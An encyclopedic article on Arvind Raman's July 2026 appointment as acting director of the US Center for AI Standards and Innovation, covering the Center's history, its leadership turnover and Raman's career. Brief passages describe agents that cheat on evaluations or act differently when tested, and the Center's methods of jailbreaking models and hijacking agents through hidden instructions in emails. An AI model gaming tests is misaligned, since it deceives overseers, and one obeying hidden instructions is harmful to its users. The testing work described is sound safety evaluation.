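# Arvind Raman as acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

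## The Center and what its director does

On 20 July 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Arvind Raman, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would also serve as acting director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government unit that tests advanced AI models. Chris Fall was leaving after three months, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

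An acting director carries out the director's duties while the post is vacant. The Center has always belonged to NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement methods and technical standards. Most of what NIST produces on AI is voluntary guidance for companies. The Center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence of any ability.

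### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Department of Commerce (2023) gave it the task of evaluating the most advanced models, developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and providing environments in which researchers could study the risks. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, adds algorithmic discrimination and privacy to the subjects the institute was to cover.

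Congress put $10 million into the fiscal 2024 budget to set up the institute, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. A year after Biden's order, the Department of Commerce reported that it had staffed the institute and assembled a consortium of about 280 members. By then the institute also had its first agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, of 29 August 2024, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest ways to make the models safer, working closely with its British counterpart.

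Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025 in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd, because the institute had worked through voluntary agreements and guidelines. The functions listed in the statement still include testing, but with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits content authentication and algorithmic discrimination. The institute's international task, which in 2023 was to align its work with similar bodies in allied countries, became guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign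 governments and securing US dominance of international AI standards.

A week later, NIST (2025) confirmed to its advisory committee that the Center would stay inside the agency. In March 2026, NIST (2026) briefed the same committee on the Center's focus areas, none of which included the word "safety". The first was spreading the use of AI through the US economy, followed by competing with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

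Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same core mission under a new label. MacKenzie's reading fits the Center's testing work better. The Center kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in renegotiated form, signed agreements with three more developers, and still had an agreement with the British institute in March 2026. Carvao's reading fits the rest of the remit better, since the subjects dropped were the ones with no direct link to national security or competition.

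Lutnick's list still defines the Center's work. The Center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats it almost word for word, with "SI" where the 2025 text had "AI". The Center is industry's primary contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It compares American models with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and searches adversaries' models for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has planted for later use. With the rest of NIST, it writes guidelines and helps industry draft voluntary standards. One draft guideline, open for public comment until the end of March 2026, advises testers on how to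 get valid, reproducible results from automated evaluations.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and risks before its developer releases it. The Center mostly wants to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Only the developer has such a model before release, so the Center needs the developer's consent before it can begin testing.

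That consent takes the form of a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's March 2026 briefing, it provides for access to the model before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. The waiver allows the Center's staff to jailbreak the model, which means tricking it into doing things its developer trained it to refuse. Ordinary customers could lose their accounts for trying this.

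The developer then gives the Center access to the model, frequently in a version with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explained in May 2026. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals, so they measure its capability with the safeguards removed. Testing the model with its safeguards in place measures how well they hold. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to make such models available to the government for up to 30 days before passing them to trusted partners.

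The Center uses automated test sets to measure models' general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the specialist teams that test for dangerous uses. The cyber team uses automated and human-assisted tests to see whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them, and automate the steps of an attack. The chemistry and biology team tests, among other things, how well a model predicts and designs biological molecules.

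The Center also tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, for resistance to hijacking. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. To study this, the Center's staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built an evolutionary search system that tries many variants of an attack, keeps the more successful ones and develops them further. They measure a model's security by how much searching it takes to break it. Testing with a fixed list of attacks often makes a model look more secure than it is, because real attackers adapt. The Center has also published research on agents that cheat on evaluations to score higher.

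The Center chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose other members in March 2026 were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from these agencies may take part in the Center's tests and regularly give feedback. This helps to explain why the Center's agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments, although its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. Under separate research and data agreements, private organisations such as the evaluator METR, the think tank RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio give the Center access to resources including private benchmarks, whose questions are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

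After testing, the Center shares the results with the developer in confidence so that the company can improve its safeguards. Any changes to the product are voluntary. The taskforce also passes findings to national security agencies for their own use.

The Center does not have to publish its evaluations. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40, some of them on unreleased models, and the public has seen only part of this work. Confidentiality is much less of an obstacle with open-weight models, which the Center can test without an agreement because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Both model reports named in the March 2026 briefing are about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

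### Who takes part, and what the Center cannot do

By May 2026 five developers had announced agreements. The first two were Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2024 memoranda the Center has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May, leaving Meta as the only major US developer without an agreement. On 24 June, a month before Raman became acting director, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the administration had been urging Meta by email to submit its most capable models.

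The Center has no power to license models or block their release, whatever it finds. The executive order of June 2026 did not change this. Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no mandatory licensing or approval process, according to Le360's *White House to hold AI safety talks*, which drew on Reuters.

Other officials can restrict a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models over concerns about their offensive cyber capabilities, and lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the Center's researchers had tested the company's earlier and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of the Center's opinion, but it suggests how the Center can matter without any power of its own, by giving technical judgements to people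 who can impose or lift restrictions.

### Money and staff

The Center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress provided the same dollar amount to set up the institute in fiscal 2024, before it had an agreement with any developer.

The Associated Press calls the Center "tiny" and mentions departures, and NIST's careers page describes its teams as small, but neither gives a headcount. The careers page lists six teams. Three cover cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security. The frontier assessment team works with developers on pre-deployment evaluations and briefs the rest of the government on the state of the field. The applied systems team studies AI in real workplaces, including uplift, or how much better people perform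 a task with AI help than without it. The partnerships team manages the agreements and works on guidelines and standards. None of the six was hiring as of 30 September 2026. The Center has offices in Washington and San Francisco and employs only US citizens.

### The director's post

NIST's pages assign tasks to the Center as a whole, so the director's own powers must partly be inferred. Officials above the director set the Center's mandate. The 2026 agreements follow the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, a White House programme from July 2025 that gave the Center seventeen tasks. Congress provides the money, and developers decide whether to release their models. The director runs the Center within these limits, and presumably decides which models to test first, how to divide a small staff between urgent pre-release tests and slower work on guidelines, what terms to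 seek from developers, and how to report the findings. Because the budget is so small, deciding what to leave untested may matter as much as any of these.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) shows how the Secretary and the director divided their work in mid-June 2026. Lutnick, who had just restored his standing in the administration with the letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, was leading meetings about access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington.

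The Commerce Secretary appears to choose the director, without a Senate vote. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* records the first appointment, on 7 February 2024, when Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, then an economic policy adviser to President Biden. According to Mitchell, the Commerce Department also selected Fall in 2026. Neither NIST's notice about Kelly nor Lutnick's 2025 statement cites a law on how to fill the post, so the evidence comes mainly from how directors have been appointed in practice. The speed of the changes in April 2026 also suggests that the Senate doesn't vote. One director started and left within days, and Fall had the job by the end of the month, far faster than the Senate normally confirms anyone.

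The director of NIST is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, a post that requires nomination by the President and confirmation by the Senate. Raman was confirmed and took the oath on 30 June 2026, three weeks before the department announced his appointment as acting director of the Center. The Center reports directly to the NIST director, so the appointment left Raman reporting to himself.

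## April to July 2026: Collin Burns and Chris Fall leave the directorship

The Center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down in February 2025 after a year in the post. President Trump had taken office the month before and revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which left the institute's direction in doubt, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. The institute had no permanent leader later that month, when Meyer (2025) covered threatened layoffs at NIST in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

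The Center went without a director for about fourteen months. NIST had no permanent head in that period either. According to NIST's *Our Leadership Team*, Craig Burkhardt, who became NIST's deputy director in January 2025, was to act as its director until the Senate confirmed a new one. Somebody presumably ran the Center from day to day, since it had reported on DeepSeek's models by March 2026, but the MeriTalk, Axios and Daily Signal articles about the later changes don't name anyone.

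Zhang (张) writes in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that David Sacks led the Center until March 2026. This is almost certainly a mistake. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar, and the article's title calls Fall Trump's newly appointed "AI czar", so Zhang seems to have confused that job with the Center's directorship.

### Four days in April

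The administration first chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, as director. MeriTalk reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024. Burns started at the Center on Monday 20 April 2026, and by the end of that Thursday the Commerce Department had given the job to Chris Fall.

The department presented this as a change of plan. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), it had picked Burns but selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, without saying why. The article, published in the conservative Daily Signal, at first said that Burns would leave the Center. The site later removed this claim and added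 a note about the change.

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said that the White House had pushed Burns out on the Thursday. Two people told the paper that officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. One of them added that some senior White House figures had received no briefing on his selection beforehand.

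Both accounts could be right about the timing, because a new employee's first week is mostly onboarding. They differ about whether the department changed its own mind, as in Commerce's version, or the White House overruled it, as in the Post's. The Post's version explains more, because a department doesn't normally replace a director within a week of hiring him, and late objections from White House officials who had only just heard of him would account for the haste. Still, the evidence for the reason comes from anonymous sources, and the department's statements to the Daily Signal do not mention Anthropic.

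MeriTalk later summarized the Post's report as saying that the White House removed Burns after it "realized" he had worked for Anthropic, which goes a little further than the report itself. His time there was publicly known, and the Commerce Department presumably knew about it. More likely, the people who objected learned late that the department had hired him.

### Why Anthropic mattered

Burns was hired from Anthropic while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology, but the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

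Parts of the government were nonetheless using Anthropic's technology. Axios had reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had made available to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking capabilities, as Mitchell noted. As the Center's director, Burns would have supervised tests of his former employer's most sensitive product during the company's lawsuit with the administration.

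Whatever the state of the lawsuit, one could reasonably object that a director who has just left one developer might favour it, and would also see confidential results about its competitors. Governments usually manage such conflicts by requiring officials to sell their shares and stay out of certain decisions. Burns had apparently dealt with the shares. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in a post that Burns had forfeited valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. According to the Post's account, as relayed by Slashdot, the officials were concerned about his association with a company that had been fighting the administration. The account does not mention doubts about fair testing.

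Ball wrote angrily that Burns had been "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face" and called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". He also wrote that Burns had "obviously" lost the job because of Anthropic, but this seems to be an inference from the public facts and adds no independent evidence to the Post's report.

Nimitz Tech's newsletter *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) connected the episode with the government's wider difficulty in recruiting technical talent. The problem is acute for the Center because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies whose models it tests. An administration that rules out people from one of the largest of these companies has fewer candidates. Burns's treatment may also have discouraged people at other companies, who would have to give up a job and shares for a post they might lose in a week.

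### Chris Fall's three months

Fall's background was in government science. He had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He had also been assistant director for defence programmes at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he led work on national security and international affairs. In the second half of the first Trump administration, he directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Zhang adds that he was also acting director of ARPA-E, the department's advanced energy research agency, for a time. He then spent nearly four years as vice president for applied sciences at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to the LinkedIn profile that MeriTalk consulted.

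None of these jobs was specifically about AI, so the department had replaced an AI specialist with an experienced research manager. Its spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership" and said the department had selected him "to serve as the next Director", without describing the appointment as temporary.

Twelve days later, on 5 May, the Center announced agreements with three more developers. Negotiations had probably begun before Fall arrived. The Center then removed the details from its website without a public explanation, and the removal attracted attention later in May, according to Quartz (2026). The removal does not seem to have ended the agreements, because in July Quartz still listed all three companies as working with the Center.

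At the start of June, tensions with Anthropic appeared to have eased after the company's chief executive visited the White House, the Miami Herald reported, and the executive order of 2 June left testing voluntary. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to stop foreign users from reaching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, and the company took both offline. "We never wanted this to happen", a White House official told Axios, adding that the administration's hands were tied. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the same official called the Pentagon dispute completely unrelated, but complained that Anthropic could not communicate effectively in either case.

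Fall's part in this is hard to establish, because he was one of several officials working on the problem and most of the others outranked him. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was the point of contact when Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. While Fall held his technical meetings in Washington, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was holding others. According to Axios' sources, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

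Zhang writes that the Center played no central role in the affair and concludes that the administration was sidelining it. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the safeguard tests that Anthropic credited to the Center probably supplied some of the evidence for Lutnick's decision to lift the controls. He lifted them at the end of June, after Anthropic's safety plans satisfied him.

Zhang's other example is Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity programme that the White House launched in early July. It would let the government decide which partners get access to the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report that Quartz cites. Zhang, also citing CNBC, notes that the agencies named as participants included the Commerce Department but not the Center. The Center is part of the Commerce Department, so its absence from the list is only weak evidence that it had no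 role.

By contrast, Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that by July the White House had made the Center's work one of its main ways of judging which models represent a step change in cyber and other capabilities. The two accounts could both be true if the administration wanted more of the Center's test results but gave it little say in how to respond to them.

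Some in Congress were already taking their concerns about the Center to the White House rather than to Fall. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, about reports that the Center had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Neither official is formally in charge of the Center, but Budd presumably thought they could explain the instruction better than Fall or Lutnick.

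Fall's views on these events are unknown. The articles about his appointment and departure quote department spokespeople but include no statement from him.

### The resignation becomes public

On Monday 20 July, the Daily Signal and Axios each reported Fall's resignation as a scoop. In the Daily Signal, Mitchell relied on two unnamed sources familiar with the matter. Axios had confirmation from Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesperson, and later updated its article with a statement from another spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer. Her statement referred to Fall's "departure" and named Raman as acting director. The department gave the same sentence to the Daily Signal and to CyberScoop, the cybersecurity news site Johnson writes for.

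Neither the department nor the White House gave a reason. Johnson noted that the department had provided no further details, and a Trump spokesperson declined to comment, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz. Straight Arrow News, citing Axios, wrote that Fall had confirmed the resignation himself, but Axios attributed the confirmation to the department.

An unnamed Commerce official gave the closest thing to an explanation, telling Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

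This may be true, since the department chose Fall in the same week that it lost Burns and might well have wanted somebody reliable in the post while it looked for someone else. But in April the department called him "the next Director" without qualification. The search for candidates does not settle the question either. Raman had been sworn in only three weeks earlier, so a search that he led could hardly have begun before July, unless he started it before taking office. By then Fall might already have told his superiors that he was leaving, or they might have decided to replace him. It is also odd that a department that had planned a short appointment from the start had no successor ready when it ended.

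Fall resigned after the dispute over Anthropic's models, the reported halt to publication and the launch of Gold Eagle, but none of the reports of 20 July cites a source who connects the resignation to any of them. There is much less evidence about why Fall left than about why Burns did, since several people described Burns's removal to the Post.

### Reactions

Journalists mostly treated the resignation as a sign of disorder, though they disagreed about how many directors the administration had lost. MeriTalk counted two in three months, which matches the known dates. Straight Arrow News counted three AI testing chiefs in about a year but named only Burns and Fall. The unnamed third could be Kelly, but she had left seventeen months before the resignation, and Biden's Commerce Secretary had appointed her. Zhang also counted three, by including Sacks.

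Quartz called Fall's departure the latest disruption for an agency whose direction had changed repeatedly. Axios stressed that the Center would be without permanent leadership while the administration debated its next steps on AI standards and oversight. Zhang argued that frequent leadership changes made it harder for AI companies and their investors to plan for federal requirements.

The turnover extended beyond the Center. Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year to join a presidential advisory council, and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the administration's AI policy, had planned to leave by the end of June. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was also leaving, which Axios said would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. The Information blamed staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views for upending the administration's plans to avoid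 regulation.

The administration answered this sort of criticism in June, when Axios reported the friction between Bessent and Cairncross. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the President's team was "working closely together" on cybersecurity and American leadership in AI. Her reply came a month before Fall resigned and did not concern the Center directly. In July, the Commerce Department answered that Fall had only ever been temporary, that Raman would continue to oversee the Center, and that a new director would follow within weeks.

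Burns's departure is the strongest evidence of disorder. If the Post's sources were right, the Commerce Department hired him without the agreement of senior White House officials, who then made it reverse the decision after he had started work. Fall's resignation is more ambiguous, because it would be an ordinary handover if his appointment was temporary, as claimed. Even so, Raman was the third person in charge of the Center in exactly three months, and the department was already looking for a fourth. Despite these changes, the Center signed three new agreements in this period and continued to test models.

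The vacancy came at a busy time for another part of the Center's work, comparing American and foreign models. On Friday 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outperformed the best American models on some tasks, such as front-end coding. The release revived a push within the administration to restrict Chinese models, according to an Axios report cited by Straight Arrow News. The administration was also weighing sanctions against Chinese companies over allegations that they had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, argued publicly that the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic.

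The most prominent industry proposal for change came before the resignation. After the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Zhang observed that the proposal closely resembled the Center's original mission. Google DeepMind was already working with the Center under its own agreement, signed less than two months before the controls were lifted.

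Since before Fall's arrival, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had been calling for a law to make the Center a permanent unit of NIST. MeriTalk mentioned the proposal again in its report on the resignation. Such a law would make it harder for a future Commerce Secretary to abolish the Center or change its mission. It would not have kept Burns or Fall in office unless it also gave the director a fixed term or protection from dismissal.

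## Arvind Raman's career and his confirmation as NIST director

Before he joined the government, Raman worked at Purdue University in Indiana for 25 years, first as a mechanical engineer who measured very small structures and later as an administrator. The NIST directorship was his first federal post, according to MeriTalk's Hansen.

Raman grew up in north India, where his mother taught chemistry and his father's civil service job kept the family moving. He earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi in 1991, then left for Purdue with $600 and one suitcase, according to Purdue University's *'Once-in-a-generation opportunity'*. He finished a master's degree there in 1993 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1999. After brief postdoctoral work in Darmstadt, Germany, he returned to Purdue as an assistant professor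 in 2000. Early in that job he spent a month doing research at NIST, which he told senators in his *Statement of Arvind Raman* (2026) was the start of many collaborations with the agency.

Raman calls himself an "accidental administrator". He became associate dean for global engineering programmes in May 2014, senior associate dean for the faculty in December 2017, executive associate dean in December 2019 and dean of engineering on 1 April 2023.

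### Atomic force microscopy

Most of Raman's best-known research concerns the atomic force microscope, which works by touch instead of light. A sharp tip on the end of a tiny flexible beam, called a cantilever, moves across the sample. Forces between the tip and the surface bend the cantilever or change the way it vibrates, and the microscope turns these changes into a map of the surface's height. The same signals also depend on how stiff or sticky the surface is, but working out those properties requires a mathematical model of how the tip and the sample interact. The forces aren't proportional to distance, so the problem suits Raman's speciality, nonlinear dynamics.

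Physicists dominated the field, and Raman said in Purdue University's *Professor's research breaks traditional boundaries of Mechanical Engineering* that his group had to work hard to show what mechanical engineers could add. Thousands of researchers have used the group's simulation tools. Raman has also worked on human balance, including devices to steady elderly people and Parkinson's patients, and on manufacturing flexible electronics in long rolls.

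He helped make the microscope fast enough to watch living cells change. A detailed map of a whole cell's mechanical properties used to take more than ten minutes. *Fast, multi-frequency, and quantitative nanomechanical mapping of live cells* (Cartagena-Rivera, Wang and colleagues, 2015), with Raman as last author, describes a change to the signal that keeps the microscope's tip at the right height. Microscopes normally used the size of the cantilever's vibration, which barely changes over something as soft as a cell. The team instead used the cantilever's average bending, which was about twelve times as sensitive over the cell's nucleus, and kept the vibration for working out stiffness. Their fastest images took 50 seconds, about a twentieth of the previous time. They then blocked a tumour-suppressing protein in breast cancer cells and watched the outer part of a cell contract within two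 minutes.

### What he ran as dean

Purdue University's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026) credits his deanship with record research spending and donations, and says that Purdue came to award more engineering degrees a year than any other university. It gives no budget figures. Before he became dean, Raman directed LASER PULSE, a research programme on problems in developing countries, and its funding is a clearer measure of the money he had managed. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) provided up to $70 million over five years. That averages up to $14 million a year, more than the Center's annual budget.

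Semiconductors matter to NIST because it manages funds under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Purdue expanded in this field while Raman was dean, and the memory chip maker SK hynix decided to build a $4 billion plant in the university's research park. When Purdue launched an institute for chips and AI, Raman said such programmes were helping to make Indiana "the Silicon Heartland", according to Purdue University's *New institute set to redefine AI and semiconductor research at Purdue*. But his predecessor, Mark Lundstrom, stayed on as chief semiconductor officer and led semiconductor activities across the university, according to Purdue University's *Arvind Raman selected as the next dean of Purdue’s College of Engineering*, so Raman wasn't mainly responsible for this work.

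Raman also had some experience of setting standards. In October 2024 he joined the board of governors of the Global Trusted Tech Standard, an initiative of the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy to establish a widely recognised standard for trustworthy technology.

### Experience with AI

Raman had used AI as a research tool, but he had no known experience testing frontier models and had never worked for an AI developer. His Purdue University faculty page does not list AI among his research interests.

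*Machine Learning Approach to Characterize the Adhesive and Mechanical Properties* (Rajabifar, Meyers and colleagues, 2022), on which Raman was the senior author, is his closest paper to AI evaluation. The team could simulate what the microscope would record on a material with known properties, but could not solve the equations in reverse to get the properties from a recording. They therefore trained an algorithm on many simulations to infer the properties. Its estimates from real recordings of three rubbery polymers agreed well with the polymers' known properties. This is a competent use of machine learning, but checking a small algorithm against known answers is much easier than finding out what a general-purpose model can do.

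Raman's lack of ties to the industry was in one way an advantage, because officials had distrusted Burns's connection with Anthropic even though Burns had to give up his shares in the company to run the Center. The financial disclosure Raman filed as a nominee, published in ProPublica's *Arvind Raman*, lists investment funds, cash and property but no shares in individual companies. He did keep a tie to Purdue, where he planned to take unpaid leave from his professorship.

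### The hearing and the written answers

President Trump nominated Raman in the autumn of 2025, and the Senate Commerce Committee held his hearing on 5 March 2026. On AI, Raman spoke mostly about standards. He argued that when America leads in setting them, the rules of international commerce reflect values such as free markets, privacy and freedom of speech, and that other countries' "state-based ideas" would fill any vacuum. Nextgov's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026) reports that NIST officials under Biden also wanted American AI standards to lead the world. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about bringing industry and government together on a common AI standard, Raman said he would "proudly play" that role.

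Senators of both parties were more worried about manufacturing. NIST had been withholding money that Congress had approved for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps smaller manufacturers. Raman was unfamiliar with the programme's details but promised to restore the money once officials had resolved the findings of an inspector general's investigation, according to Clare Zhang (2026), in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*. He was also unfamiliar with a revenue-sharing clause in NIST's call for semiconductor research proposals, and Cantwell told him to read it and come back with his views. His written answers about the manufacturing money were more guarded. When asked whether NIST must pay out money that Congress has appropriated, he replied that he would follow legal counsel's advice.

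The exchange about political independence was short. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether Raman would return NIST to its "apolitical mission" and keep it from serving "divisive left-wing ideology", even under the guise of safety. Raman said he would. Nextgov attributes the quoted words to Raman, but Clare Zhang attributes them to Cruz and reports that Raman only agreed. Either way, Raman promised to keep out left-wing politics, and Cruz did not ask about pressure from the administration that had nominated Raman. When the Democrat Ed Markey asked about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Raman said he was "not in a position" to comment.

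Cantwell also asked in writing about changes to Raman's résumé. He gave the committee a 35-page version on 25 February and replaced it with a 30-page version the next day. According to her question in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), the cuts included passages about diversity initiatives and work for USAID. As a new dean in 2023, he had said he wanted more women, first-generation students and minorities in the college. Raman answered that the final version highlighted his most impactful accomplishments, and that nobody had directed or advised him to remove anything. The passages Cantwell quoted were about subjects the Trump administration opposed, so he may have been making his record easier for Republicans to support, though he gave a different reason.

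In his written answers about the Center, Raman said that NIST should continue its model testing and focus on developing the world's best measurement science for advanced AI systems. He told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that he would prioritise evaluations of both American and adversary systems. He named a new version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a key example of useful guidance. Cruz had criticised the original framework at the hearing as a diversion from NIST's scientific mission.

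He said less about how he would do any of this. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked him how he would build a rigorous framework for AI evaluation, including the conditions under which a system can be expected to perform reliably. Raman replied with nearly the same paragraph he had given another senator and did not describe a method. He also declined to take a position on a bill to give the Center a basis in law.

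Cantwell noted that the Center had no permanent director and asked Raman to commit to ensuring that it got one. He answered that it was "premature to discuss specific personnel actions" before he had conferred with the department and Lutnick. Nominees often avoid such commitments, and he gave almost the same reply about the manufacturing programme's vacant directorship. Less than five months later, he was the Center's acting director.

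### Confirmation

The committee approved Raman by 16 votes to 12 on 12 March, with all the Republicans in favour and most of the Democrats against, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). On 11 May the Senate voted 46 to 45 to consider a large group of nominees together, and on 18 May it confirmed all 49 in a single vote of 46 to 43, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vote Summary* (2026). The Senate Press Gallery's *Monday, May 18th, 2026* (2026) describes this as a party-line vote. The confirmation vote shows little about what senators thought of Raman, because they were also voting on ambassadors and officials in several other departments. The committee vote is better evidence, but the Democrats' objections there seem to have been mainly about manufacturing and semiconductor money.

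Purdue expected Raman to start his new role on 1 June, but he took the oath from Lutnick on 30 June. The Commerce Department later said he had been reviewing candidates for the Center "over the past several weeks", which is easier to believe if he was already helping the department during June. NIST announced his arrival as its 18th director on 6 July. He replaced Burkhardt, the acting head.

### Did the Center need an AI specialist?

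The Senate considered Raman for NIST, not for the Center, and no senator asked in writing whether he had ever tested an AI model. In HSToday's *Arvind Raman Confirmed as New National Institute of Standards and Technology Director* (2026), Lutnick praises his experience in "conducting and leading innovative research" without mentioning AI. The arguments about his fitness for the Center therefore come mostly from people who were discussing other subjects.

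Luján made a good case for a measurement scientist, although he was arguing for a bill, not for Raman. He wrote that NIST had long brought rigour and repeatability to difficult measurements, and that AI urgently needed the same because it had no widely accepted way to test reliability or find the limits of a system's performance.

Raman's own research is an example of this discipline. An atomic force microscope does not measure a cell's stiffness directly, so Cartagena-Rivera and colleagues had to calculate it. When they used a simple model that treats the cell as infinitely deep, its thin edges looked stiffer than its middle. The difference disappeared with a model that accounted for the cell's thickness. Their stiffness values were also three to five times higher than those from slower methods, partly because they pressed on the cell at a different frequency. AI testers face a similar difficulty,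 because an AI model's score depends on the test as well as the model.

But AI agents, unlike cells, can behave differently when they are being tested, and the Center has published research on agents that cheat on evaluations. A tester has to decide which attacks to try and judge whether a test has shown everything a model can do. These decisions require recent experience with frontier models, which Burns had and Raman did not. Dean Ball protested Burns's removal before Raman was appointed, but his protest supports the view that the Center benefits from people who have built these models.

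Raman's background suits the Center's work on guidelines and test methods. He would have to rely on his staff for pre-deployment evaluations, as Fall presumably did. That is workable for a while, especially if the staff are good. The case for a specialist seems stronger for a permanent director, because the Center's most urgent work is testing frontier models and it can already get measurement expertise from the rest of NIST.

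## July 2026: the acting appointment and the duties it carried

In a one-sentence statement to Axios, a Commerce Department spokesperson announced that Raman would "continue to oversee CAISI" and also serve as its acting director. Raman had overseen the Center as NIST director since he took his oath on 30 June. On 20 July he also became its acting director, a post one level below his own.

### One person in two posts

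Legally, the appointment probably changed little. Raman could already give the Center's director instructions, and no law seems to reserve any decision for that director. An agency can probably delegate a duty unless a statute or regulation requires a particular officer to perform it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026), a legal overview for members of Congress. Raman could therefore have taken over most of Fall's work without a new title.

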